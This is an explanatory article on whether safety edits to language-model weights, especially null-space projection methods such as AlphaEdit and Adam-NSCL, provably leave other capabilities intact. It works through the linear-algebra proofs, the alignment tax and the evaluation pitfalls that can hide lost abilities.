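# Can safety edits provably leave a model's other capabilities untouched?

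## Safety edits, model weights and the geometry of preserved inputs

A safety edit is a change to the weights of a trained AI model meant to reduce harmful behaviour. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a language model learns in training and uses to continue a text. A developer can also restrain a model without changing its weights, for example by adding instructions to the prompt. But anyone who controls the prompt can delete those instructions, while a change to the weights stays in the model. However, the same weights serve every task. Many of those used to answer a request for a poison recipe are also used to answer a chemistry student's question, so an edit aimed at the first can worsen the model's answers to the second. Several recent methods come with a mathematical proof that they avoid this side effect.

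### Three ways to edit a model for safety

Direct editing alters chosen weights by formula. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, used it to make models less willing to write sexist replies on request. They paired each of 25 questions about gender with an instruction to answer in a sexist way and, separately, with an instruction to answer fairly. They ran a model on both versions to find which of its internal channels were more active under the sexist instruction. They then scored each weight by its size times that difference in activity, and rescaled the highest-scoring 4% in each matrix. Across five small models, the average share of sexist answers to test questions fell from 57.9% to 24.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points,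 and two of the models became worse at following harmless style instructions.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions, each followed by a short stock line of reasoning and a refusal. The share of harmful answers on test questions fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but the average score on three maths and science benchmarks also fell, from 63.4 to 32.5. The ordinary model that s1.1-32B was built from scores 40.8. A second dataset, with long reasoning before the refusals, lowered the average score by only about 7 points but left 30.8% of answers harmful. Many developers instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

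Unlearning is training that removes particular knowledge. It is usually tested with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced along with an unlearning method for two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. The paper withheld another 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these tracked accuracy on the public questions both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the models lost more than the answers to the public questions. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a common method, RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activity in a few neighbouring layers and restricts which weights may change. Experimenters usually add a "retain set" of harmless text to preserve the model's other capabilities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of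 LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), for example, uses Wikidata, a large factual database, as the retain set and MMLU to detect side effects. Results are improving, and the method in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) brings accuracy on the hazardous questions close to chance while keeping more of the MMLU score than aggressive training-based unlearning does.

### The alignment tax and catastrophic forgetting

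Researchers call the loss of general ability that accompanies safety training the alignment tax, or safety tax. Concern about it dates back at least to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which tested for it with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The prompt made small models write worse code but larger models write better code. A few months later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found the tax in actual training, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, got worse on reading comprehension, a common-sense test and translation from French.

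Researchers disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably" in its definition. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as the drop in performance from before safety training to after it, and as zero where there is no drop. Many of the values in their comparison of existing methods are near zero. On a 14-billion-weight model with an average score of 73.4 across maths, coding and knowledge tests, one method (TARS) lowered the score by less than a point and another (Alpha-Align) lowered it by nine. TARS caused no drop on a much smaller model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also finds that the evidence supports measuring safety and ability together, but not assuming a loss. The size of the tax depends on the method, so it is reasonable to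 look for methods that avoid it.

Part of the tax resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that trains on something new tends to quickly lose what it learned before. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) traces the problem to papers from 1989 and 1990. It happens because training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error on the current examples, without accounting for earlier tasks, so a weight that matters for translation has no more protection from change than any other.

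Researchers in continual learning were the first to study how a network can learn a new task without losing old ones. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats safety training as a case of this problem in which the training objective changes along with the data. The paper adds that interference between old and new learning is only one source of the alignment tax, since poorly chosen data, a badly specified objective and excessive refusal can also lower scores. A model that has learned to refuse harmless questions scores lower on them even if it has forgotten nothing, so preventing forgetting will not necessarily help.

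### What a weight matrix does

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as an activation vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks multiply activation vectors by weight matrices.

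A weight matrix W is a rectangular table of weights. If it has d columns and m rows, it turns an activation vector x of d numbers into an output Wx of m numbers, each of them a weighted sum of the entries of x. This map is linear: doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. The model as a whole is not linear, because other operations sit between the matrices. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, a method for correcting facts in a model, write the feed-forward block as

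m = W_out σ( W_in γ(h + a) ),

where h is the token's vector from the layer below, a is the output of attention, γ rescales the numbers and σ is a non-linear function. They treat W_out as a memory. Its input is a "key" that encodes a subject and a relation, such as the latest Olympic Games and where they took place, and its output is a "value" that encodes the answer, Paris. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, apply the same idea to safety. They compute the key that a harmful word produces, search for a value that leads to a safe reply, and solve an equation for the change to the matrix that links the two.

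Linearity makes the immediate effect of any such change easy to state. If Δ is the table of changes, the edited matrix gives

(W + Δ)x = Wx + Δx.

The output for x stays the same exactly when Δx = 0.

### Preserved inputs, null space and projector

An editor who wants to leave some behaviour unchanged first chooses a preservation set, a sample of texts that represents that behaviour. The editor then runs the unedited model on these texts and collects the activation vectors that enter each weight matrix to be edited. These vectors are the preserved inputs. They form the columns of a matrix, K₀, and each edited weight matrix has its own K₀. Fang and colleagues build K₀ from 100,000 random Wikipedia facts, with one column per fact. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which brought the technique to safety training,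 uses 1,000 samples of common-sense, maths and coding text, with one column per token.

The aim is now to find a Δ that gives zero on every column of K₀, which can be described using a few terms from linear algebra. A subspace is a set of vectors that contains all sums and multiples of its members, such as a line or a plane through the origin. The span of some vectors is the subspace of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them, and their rank is the number of independent directions in it. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. The protected subspace is the span of the preserved inputs. The null space, as this literature uses the term, consists of the input directions orthogonal to every preserved input.

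As a two-dimensional example, let the preserved inputs be (1, 1) and (2, 2). The second is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1 and the protected subspace is the diagonal line through both. The null space is the other diagonal, through (1, −1), because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Let the weight matrix have a single row, W = (3, 1), and suppose that safety training would add Δ = (2, 0) to it. This would raise the output for (1, 1) from 4 to 6.

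The projector P is the matrix that removes an update's component in the protected subspace. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) writes it as P = I − UUᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged and the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. In the example, P has the rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), and the projected update ΔP is (1, −1).

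| Input | Output before the edit | Change under Δ | Change under ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), preserved | 4 | +2 | 0 |
| (2, 2), preserved | 8 | +4 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | +2 | +1 |
| (1, −1), in the null space | 2 | +2 | +2 |

The edit has its full effect on inputs in the null space and no effect on the preserved inputs. It has half its effect on (1, 0), which has a component in each subspace. A safety edit therefore weakens when the inputs it targets resemble the preserved ones. Adding (1, 0) to the preservation set would raise the rank to 2. The protected subspace would then be the whole plane, P would be zero, and no edit would be possible.

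Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, and K₀ may have 100,000 columns or more. Fang and colleagues therefore work with the smaller square matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, which has the same null space. A standard decomposition of this matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the preserved inputs lies along that direction. Directions with eigenvalue zero make up the null space. Since real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, Fang and colleagues also include directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01, and Niu and colleagues include those up to 0.0005, so the null space they use is approximate.

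### Projection beside replay and distance penalties

The technique comes from continual learning. Hess and colleagues review work from around 2018 onward that restricts training on each new task to directions orthogonal to the layer inputs of old tasks. They report that each task leaves fewer directions for the next, and that the methods work poorly or fail when the inputs of different tasks overlap heavily.

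The two main alternatives to projection are replay and distance penalties. Replay mixes old data into the new training. Ouyang and colleagues did this with InstructGPT, adding updates that made the original training text more likely, and greatly reduced the performance losses without making the models less popular with human raters. *SuRe* (2025) finds that even simple replay is a strong baseline for continual learning in language models. Distance penalties penalise the model for moving away from the original, in either its weights or its outputs. Reinforcement learning commonly uses a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have shifted. Niu and colleagues drop that penalty because it can pull the model back towards the unsafe original. Hess and colleagues point out that replay and penalties change what training optimises, while projection changes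 how it does so. With replay or a penalty, a large enough gain in safety can still outweigh some damage to old skills. An exact projection rules out that trade at the preserved inputs, which is why it allows a proof and the other two methods do not.

Researchers who use projection describe the proof in broad terms. Fang and colleagues write that an edited model's output stays the same for questions about the preserved knowledge, and Niu and colleagues that their method preserves the model's "original core capabilities". The proof covers only a recorded set of input vectors to a matrix. Even for those inputs, *BetaEdit* (2026) measured changes that grew as edits accumulated, and attributed them to the use of an approximate null space. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) accordingly limits the guarantee to an exact null space.

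## What it would mean to leave capabilities untouched

There are several claims of different strength between a guarantee about recorded vectors and a promise to preserve a model's core capabilities, and it is easy to prove one of them but report another.

A developer might want a safety edit to leave a model's grasp of school chemistry alone. The preservation set is 1,000 chemistry questions with worked answers, drawn at random from a large question bank. "Untouched" could then mean any of five things, listed from least to most beneficial to a user.

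| Claim | What it says about the edited model | In the chemistry example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | One layer's outputs are identical on the preserved inputs | An edited matrix gives the same numbers for every vector recorded from the 1,000 texts |
| (b) | The whole model's outputs are identical on the preservation set | At every point in the 1,000 texts, each possible next token has the same probability as before |
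| (c) | Average loss on that set changes by at most a stated amount | On average, the model predicts the 1,000 texts about as well as before |
| (d) | Performance on the distribution the set came from changes little | The model gets about as many questions right across the whole bank |
| (e) | The capability survives on any input that calls for it | The model can still do chemistry in a lab report, in Portuguese or halfway through a coding task |

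### Which claims imply which

Claim (a) implies (b) if K₀ includes the vector of every token in the set and (a) holds at every edited matrix. The rest of the model then receives the same numbers and produces the same outputs. If K₀ has one column per fact, as Fang and colleagues describe theirs, the guarantee does not cover the other tokens in each sentence. Claim (b) does not imply (a), because changes at two edited matrices can cancel out.

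Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For each token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Identical probabilities give identical loss, so (b) implies (c). Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, an editing method that aims at (c) directly, start from a constraint that can be written as

|L(θ) − L(θ₀)| ≤ ε,

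where L is the average loss on a reference set, θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after the edit, and ε is the tolerance. This does not imply (b), because better predictions on some texts can offset worse ones on others. Logically, then, (c) is weaker than (b). It stands higher in the table because it concerns how well the model does, as (d) and (e) also do.

Neither (b) nor (c) implies (d). The developer built the edit around those 1,000 texts, so good results on them are poor evidence about the rest of the bank. A fresh random sample from the bank would be better evidence. If the edit had changed a fraction p of the bank's answers, the chance of seeing no change in n fresh questions would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. If none of the answers to 1,000 fresh questions changed, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the edit changed fewer than about 0.3% of the bank's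 answers.

Even then, (e) would not follow, because an average can hide a total loss in a small area. If one question in 500 is about radioactive decay, an edit that wiped out the topic would lower the score by at most 0.2 percentage points. A question bank in English also provides no evidence about the model's chemistry skills in Portuguese. Conversely, (e) does imply (d) if every question in the bank requires the capability. But (e) does not imply (b), because a model can keep a skill and word its answers differently.

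### Equal scores, different answers

Developers usually check (d) by comparing benchmark scores before and after a change, but a model's score can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found this with compression, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Compression usually changed accuracy by 2% or less, while the share of answers that changed could be 5% or more, and reached 13.6%. The paper calls these changes "flips".

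Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons from public test records. In 145 of them, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those, the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. Across the 145 comparisons, the median share of questions that changed in either direction was about 7%.

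Equal scores are therefore compatible with (d) and are not evidence for (b). *Accuracy is Not All You Need* also had GPT-4 judge the models' written answers, and the models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. This is evidence against the objection that flips are mostly lucky guesses lost and gained.

Small tests add a further problem. A test that finds no difference may simply have too few questions to detect one. Singh calculates how many questions it takes to establish that two models score within a margin m of each other:

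n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m)²,

where p is now the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The constants allow a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent. Singh puts the chance of success at 80% if their true accuracy is equal, but the formula gives only about 60%. For 80%, 0.842 has to become 1.282. On MMLU, compression typically gives p = 0.14, so a margin of 2 percentage points takes 2,164 questions by Singh's formula and about 3,000 by the corrected one. Halving the margin quadruples the number. Edits may disturb more or fewer answers than compression does, so an editor would have to measure p. But if it were similar, the 200 questions per benchmark that Ikram and colleagues use could reliably establish equality only to within about 7.7 points. Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression had done no real harm, and none of them had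 set a margin in advance.

### Removing knowledge that a legitimate skill uses

Some edits are meant to break (e) for part of a subject. A vaccine researcher needs some of the same virology as someone building a weapon, and *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and benign knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. If the capability is defined as "virology", successfully unlearning the hazardous part violates (e). The developer has to claim to preserve something narrower, such as "answering benign virology questions", and that claim is only as clear as the distinction between benign and hazardous questions.

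Even a clear definition of which capabilities to remove and which to keep does not prevent the removal from damaging the ones to keep. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on English Wikipedia so that they differed in how much internal structure biology shared with other subjects, then used three unlearning methods to remove the biology. The more separate biology was from the other subjects, the less other knowledge each method destroyed for the same amount of biology removed. Since the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, this is good evidence that shared structure is one cause of the damage, at least in models of 254 million weights.

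Two recent proposals take opposite approaches. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) runs benign questions from the hazardous field through the model and protects the subspace spanned by the main directions of their activation vectors. This attempts something like (a) for benign questions. As with any projection, the edit weakens where hazardous inputs resemble benign ones. *Mark, Don't Erase* leaves the knowledge in the model. It trains the model to refuse a hazardous question and, in a separate exercise, to predict the hazardous answer to the same question. The paper reports that this makes refusals more selective. This edit changes when the model answers, and the capability at risk is the model's judgement about when to refuse.

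### Correct refusals as a capability

A safety edit should make a model refuse some requests it used to answer. It should also preserve the model's correct refusals and its answers to harmless requests. XSTest, a safety benchmark, tests both by mixing unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. The two kinds of request need separate scores, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the unsafe ones.

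Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, used XSTest on models that had received thousands of edits to ordinary facts, none of them intended to change the models' refusals. Llama3-8B had the best score before editing. Its score held steady until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the level of weaker models.

Preservation sets made of Wikipedia facts, or of common-sense, maths and coding text, would not reveal this. Claims (a) to (d) could all hold for such sets while the model's refusals got worse, because each claim covers only a chosen set or the distribution it was drawn from.

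### Equal probabilities, different long answers

Suppose the preservation set contains only questions and (b) holds exactly. The edited model then gives the same probabilities as before for the first token of its answer, and it picks the same token if it always chooses the most probable one. But to choose the second token, it must process the first, whose activation vectors are not in K₀. The edit can change the outputs for those vectors, so the answers can differ from the second token onward.

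Adding the original model's complete answers to the set closes this gap for those questions. The edited model then picks the same token as the original at each step, so its next input is also in the set. This argument works only if the two models' outputs on the set are exactly equal and the model always picks the most probable token. If it instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, it soon writes text outside the set.

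Very small disturbances can redirect a long answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran unedited models on 12 combinations of graphics chip, number of chips and batch size. The weights and prompts were the same and the models always picked the most probable token, so only rounding differed. For one 7-billion-weight reasoning model in a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on a mathematics competition and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers to a given problem. The answers diverged because rounding can change which token ranks first when the top two have similar probabilities. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but on another "have" led by 0.01 percentage points. The different word then led to a different chain of reasoning. Calculating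 in 32-bit numbers removed almost all of the variation.

Even an unedited model can fail this standard, because it can produce different text on another machine. A fair comparison therefore has to measure how much the original model's output varies from run to run before attributing any further differences to an edit. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models, does this by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and input orders. An approximate null space also leaves small disturbances at the preserved inputs, so it cannot guarantee that a long answer will stay the same, even for a question in the preservation set.

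### Teacher forcing and free generation

Many evaluations of edits use teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct answer up to each point and checks whether the model would pick the correct next token. The model never has to continue from its own mistakes, and the test ends where the correct answer ends. In free generation, the model continues from its own text and has to stop by itself.

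*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a question about who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is BC Jean and Toby Gad. Under teacher forcing, the edited model's predictions are "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad", which matches three words out of five and scores 60%. When the model generates freely, it answers that Beyoncé is the writer and scores zero.

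The loss in claim (c) is also teacher-forced when it is calculated on fixed texts, meaning that the model predicts each token from the text's preceding tokens and not from its own output. Claim (c) can therefore hold even if the model's own writing gets worse.

Yang and colleagues built an alternative called WILD, for "Without Intervention, Live Decoding". It differs from the usual evaluation of edits in four ways.

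| | Usual evaluation | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question | The question after task instructions |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| End of the answer | The length of the correct answer | A stop signal, such as a full stop or line break |
| Scoring | Share of tokens that match | Another language model judges correctness |

They also assembled QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets. They applied six editing methods to questions that a model had answered wrongly, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate was 96.8% under the usual evaluation and 38.5% under WILD. Averaged over three models, success on two older editing datasets also fell, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. The gap therefore comes mostly from the evaluation rather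 than the new questions.

To find out which difference mattered most, the researchers changed one at a time on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 of the questions. When the prompt included task instructions, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered the score of a fine-tuning method from 93.7% to 80.0% and that of WISE, which stores edits in added memory, from 83.8% to 59.2%. Letting the model decide when to stop often lowered scores more. When the prompt contained only the question, this change lowered the score of ROME, which writes a fact into one weight matrix, from 95.4% to 47.8% and that of the fine-tuning method from 100% to 20.2%. Edited models often gave the right answer but then repeated it or added something false. One correctly answered "April 1st" and then added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd.

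These figures measure whether edits work. Preservation is measured by locality, the share of unrelated questions that an edit leaves unaffected. Locality stayed high after a single edit, but after 1,000 successive edits to the same model, it averaged about 21% under WILD. GRACE, which keeps its edits in an external module, scored 100%, but only about 2% of its edits worked. No other method's locality exceeded about 20%. Even the good results for single edits may overstate preservation, since *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that edits consistently made models more uncertain in ways that existing benchmarks miss.

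None of the six methods uses projection, so these results are not direct evidence against it. But projection methods also look better under teacher forcing. Ikram and colleagues tested an older one, Adam-NSCL, on ZsRE and found a success rate of 98.8% with teacher forcing and 16.6% under WILD. Similarly, Suresh and Hariharan matched AlphaEdit's published probability scores, but their edited models wrote incoherent text.

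WILD can end an answer at the first full stop or line break, so it tests roughly a sentence, and a model could pass despite losing the ability to write a long proof. Longer answers are also harder to score. In a small trial on an unmodified model's written solutions to maths problems, Singh changed only the rule for finding the final number in each solution, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

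## The proof that projected updates do not change preserved inputs

Projecting the update makes it possible to prove claim (a), that an edited matrix gives the same outputs as before on the preserved inputs. If the editor also keeps certain other weights fixed, the proof extends to claim (b), that the whole model gives the same outputs as before on the preservation set. Both proofs are short and use only basic linear algebra, but meeting their assumptions is harder.

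### One weight matrix

The columns of K₀ are the preserved inputs, so the product WK₀ contains the matrix's output for each of them. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔK₀ = WK₀,

and every preserved input gives the same output as before. That is the whole theorem. It is exact, and it holds however large the update is.

The projector P turns any proposed update into one that satisfies the condition. The null space of K₀ (strictly, its left null space) is the set of vectors x for which xᵀK₀ = 0. The smaller matrix K₀K₀ᵀ has the same left null space, so the editor builds P from it.

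One direction of the argument is immediate: if xᵀK₀ = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0 as well. For the other direction, suppose that xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0. Multiplying by x on the right gives

xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx = ‖K₀ᵀx‖² = 0,

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. A sum of squares is zero only if every entry is zero, so xᵀK₀ = 0.

Because K₀K₀ᵀ is symmetric, it has a complete set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. For an eigenvector u of length 1, the eigenvalue equals ‖K₀ᵀu‖². It is zero exactly when every preserved input is orthogonal to u. The editor collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix U₂ and sets

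P = U₂U₂ᵀ.

This is the same projector as I − UUᵀ, since the columns of U and U₂ together make up the complete set.

Each column of U₂ is orthogonal to every preserved input, so U₂ᵀK₀ = 0 and therefore PK₀ = 0. For any update Δ whatsoever,

(ΔP)K₀ = Δ(PK₀) = 0.

The proof holds whether Δ came from a formula, training or a random number generator. Multiplying by P also makes the smallest change to Δ needed to satisfy the condition, measured by the sum of squared differences, so an update that already satisfies it stays the same.

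### A worked example

Suppose the preserved inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). K₀K₀ᵀ has the rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Its eigenvalues are about 2.62, 0.38 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is (0, 0, 1). P therefore keeps the third entry of an update and sets the other two to zero.

Suppose the weight matrix has the single row W = (2, 1, −1), and the safety update before projection is (0.5, −0.2, 0.4). The projected update is (0, 0, 0.4).

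| Input | Output before | After the raw update | After the projected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), preserved | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0), preserved | 3 | 3.3 | 3 |
| (5, −3, 0), never recorded | 7 | 10.1 | 7 |
| (1, 0, 1), never recorded | 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The projected update does not change either preserved output. It also does not change the output for (5, −3, 0), an input the editor never recorded, because that input equals eight times the first preserved input minus three times the second. The theorem applies to every vector in the protected subspace, not only those used to find it. The input (1, 0, 1) has a component outside that subspace, so its output changes.

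### From one matrix to a whole network

In *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) proved the result for a network with many layers and non-linear functions between them. They used induction, proving it for the first layer and then showing that it carries over from each layer to the next.

Suppose an editor changes several matrices at once, and each change gives zero on that matrix's own preserved inputs. A text from the preservation set enters the edited model as the same vectors as before, so the first edited matrix receives its recorded inputs and gives its original outputs. The non-linear function that follows then also returns the same values as before. The next edited matrix therefore receives its recorded inputs too, and so on up to the model's final output. The proof doesn't require calculating how the non-linear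 functions respond to changed inputs, because their inputs stay the same.

Training takes many steps, so Wang and colleagues use a second induction over the steps. After one projected step, the preserved texts still produce the same activation vectors at every layer, so the recorded inputs remain correct for the next step and the editor doesn't need to collect them again. The sum of projected steps is itself a projected update, because Δ₁P + Δ₂P = (Δ₁ + Δ₂)P.

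Their proof covers chains of layers like those in image classifiers. The same reasoning works for a transformer if it is applied to one operation at a time. An operation with no edited weights gives unchanged outputs when its inputs are unchanged. Every other operation is an edited matrix that receives its recorded inputs. Attention complicates the argument because it means a change at any token can affect later tokens.

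For a transformer, the extended proof has these requirements:

- The editor projects the change to each matrix against the inputs that this particular matrix received in the original model. A projector computed for one layer gives no protection at another. The matrices in an attention block that compute its queries, keys and values all receive the same vectors, so they can share a projector.
- K₀ has a column for every token position in every preserved text. If the editor recorded only the last token of "The Eiffel Tower is in", the edit could change the output for "Tower". Attention could then carry that change to the last token, and the next edited matrix would no longer receive the input recorded for it.
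- Biases stay frozen. A bias is a number added to an output whatever the input, so raising it by 0.1 raises the output for every preserved input by 0.1. An editor who wants to train biases can instead treat them as one more column of W whose input is always 1, and project that column along with the rest.
- Normalisation gains stay frozen. These are learned factors that rescale the entries of an activation vector between blocks.
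- The embeddings, which are the vectors that tokens start with, stay frozen too. The matrix that turns the last layer's vectors into token probabilities must be either frozen or projected like any other.

Even the experiments that accompanied the proof did not meet all of these conditions. Wang and colleagues penalised changes to their networks' normalisation parameters but did not forbid them, so their lemma does not strictly apply to the networks they trained.

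### Three methods from continual learning

Researchers used the one-matrix theorem to train image classifiers several years before anyone applied it to language models. *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced orthogonal weights modification (OWM). In 2021, Wang and colleagues introduced Adam-NSCL, named after Adam, a popular training algorithm, and *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy) introduced GPM. All three methods train a network on a series of tasks, typically different groups of image categories, without keeping the old images, but they differ in what they keep instead.

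| Method | Stored for each layer | What is projected | What its inventors claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWM | The projector itself, updated from the average input of each batch | The weight change that ordinary training would make | New learning does not interfere with learned tasks |
| Adam-NSCL | K₀K₀ᵀ divided by the number of inputs, as a running average over all tasks | The update that Adam proposes | Outputs on all earlier training data stay the same |
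| GPM | Perpendicular vectors along the main directions of past inputs | The gradient, before a plain training step | "Minimum to no interference" with past tasks |

OWM computes its projector as

P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ,

where the columns of A are the past inputs and α is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable. Because of α, the projection is slightly inexact. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, an update keeps a fraction α/(λ + α) of its size instead of none. With α = 0.01, the worked example above would keep about 0.4% of the update along one protected direction and 2.6% along the other.

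Using batch averages departs further from the theorem. If a batch contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (½, ½), and an update of (1, −1) leaves the output for the average unchanged. But it raises the first input's output by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. The theorem then guarantees an unchanged output only for the average, which may not correspond to any real image. *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) reports a problem found in a separate check of OWM's mathematical derivation and proposes a replacement that was significantly more accurate.

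OWM nevertheless worked well in its original tests. Zeng and colleagues used it to teach a classifier 1,000 categories of photographs one at a time, and the classifier reached 75.2% accuracy. Training on all the categories together gave 78.3%, and ordinary training on one category at a time gave 4.3%. However, a frozen, pretrained network first turned each photograph into a feature vector, and OWM trained only the single matrix that mapped these vectors to categories. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the one-matrix theorem in practice, but it does not test the induction over layers.

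Adam-NSCL does test it, on an 18-layer network. The matrix that Adam-NSCL stores stays the same size however many images the network sees, and updating it involves no approximation. The method applies the projection after Adam has computed the step. The order matters because Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, which can push an already projected gradient back into the protected subspace. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) found this with networks that learned a series of games.

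Wang and colleagues also show that a small enough projected step lowers the loss on the new task. The gradient g is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and ordinary training steps the opposite way. The projected step moves opposite to gP instead. The inner product of gP and g, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, equals ‖gP‖². This is positive unless gP is zero, in which case there is no step, so moving opposite to gP also lowers the loss. This proof applies to plain gradient descent. Their method uses Adam, whose proposed update is not the gradient, so the evidence for it is that the loss on new tasks fell in their experiments.

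On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, split here into ten tasks, Adam-NSCL finished with an average accuracy of 73.8%. Accuracy on earlier tasks had dropped by an average of 1.6 percentage points since the network learned them. On a harder series of 25 tasks, the drop was about 6 points. The lemma covers the training images, whereas the accuracy figures come from test images, so these drops do not contradict it. The loss on the training images of the first three tasks stayed roughly level as the network learned the other seven. The null space was also approximate. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library of continual-learning methods, acknowledges this but in the same passage describes the updates as satisfying the equation exactly and strictly avoiding interference.

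Saha and colleagues explain why it makes sense to store inputs in order to restrict gradients. For a single training example with input x, the gradient for a weight matrix is δxᵀ, where δ is a column of error signals from the layers above. Forgetting happens when the new x overlaps with old inputs. Projection turns the gradient into

δxᵀP = δ(Px)ᵀ,

so the matrix learns from a new example only through the part of its input that lies outside the protected subspace.

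GPM finds the main directions of past inputs from a sample of 100 to 300 examples per task. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, it reached 72.5% accuracy with no measurable forgetting, compared with 79.6% for a network trained on all the tasks together. GPM's networks had no biases, and their normalisation parameters stopped changing after the first task, so they came closer to meeting the proof's requirements than Wang and colleagues' networks did.

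The two papers report very different results for OWM. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Wang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 68.9%, with a drop of 1.9 points on earlier tasks. Saha and colleagues, using a different network, measured 50.9% and a drop of 30 points. Since both tests relied on the same theorem, the gap probably comes from tuning or from how well OWM's approximations suited each network. A proof about the exact method does little to help predict which result a new user will get.

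In most of these experiments, each task also had its own final layer, which training on later tasks did not change, and the tester told the network which task an image belonged to. A language model has one output layer for everything and no label identifying which skill a prompt requires. Saha and colleagues also tested GPM without separate final layers or task labels, on a network that learned the ten handwritten digits one by one and had to choose among all the digits learned so far. GPM's accuracy on earlier digits fell by 26 points, and a method that replays generated examples of old digits did better overall.

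### AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit, by Fang and colleagues, applied the projection to editing facts in language models. ICLR (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, named it one of its three outstanding papers.

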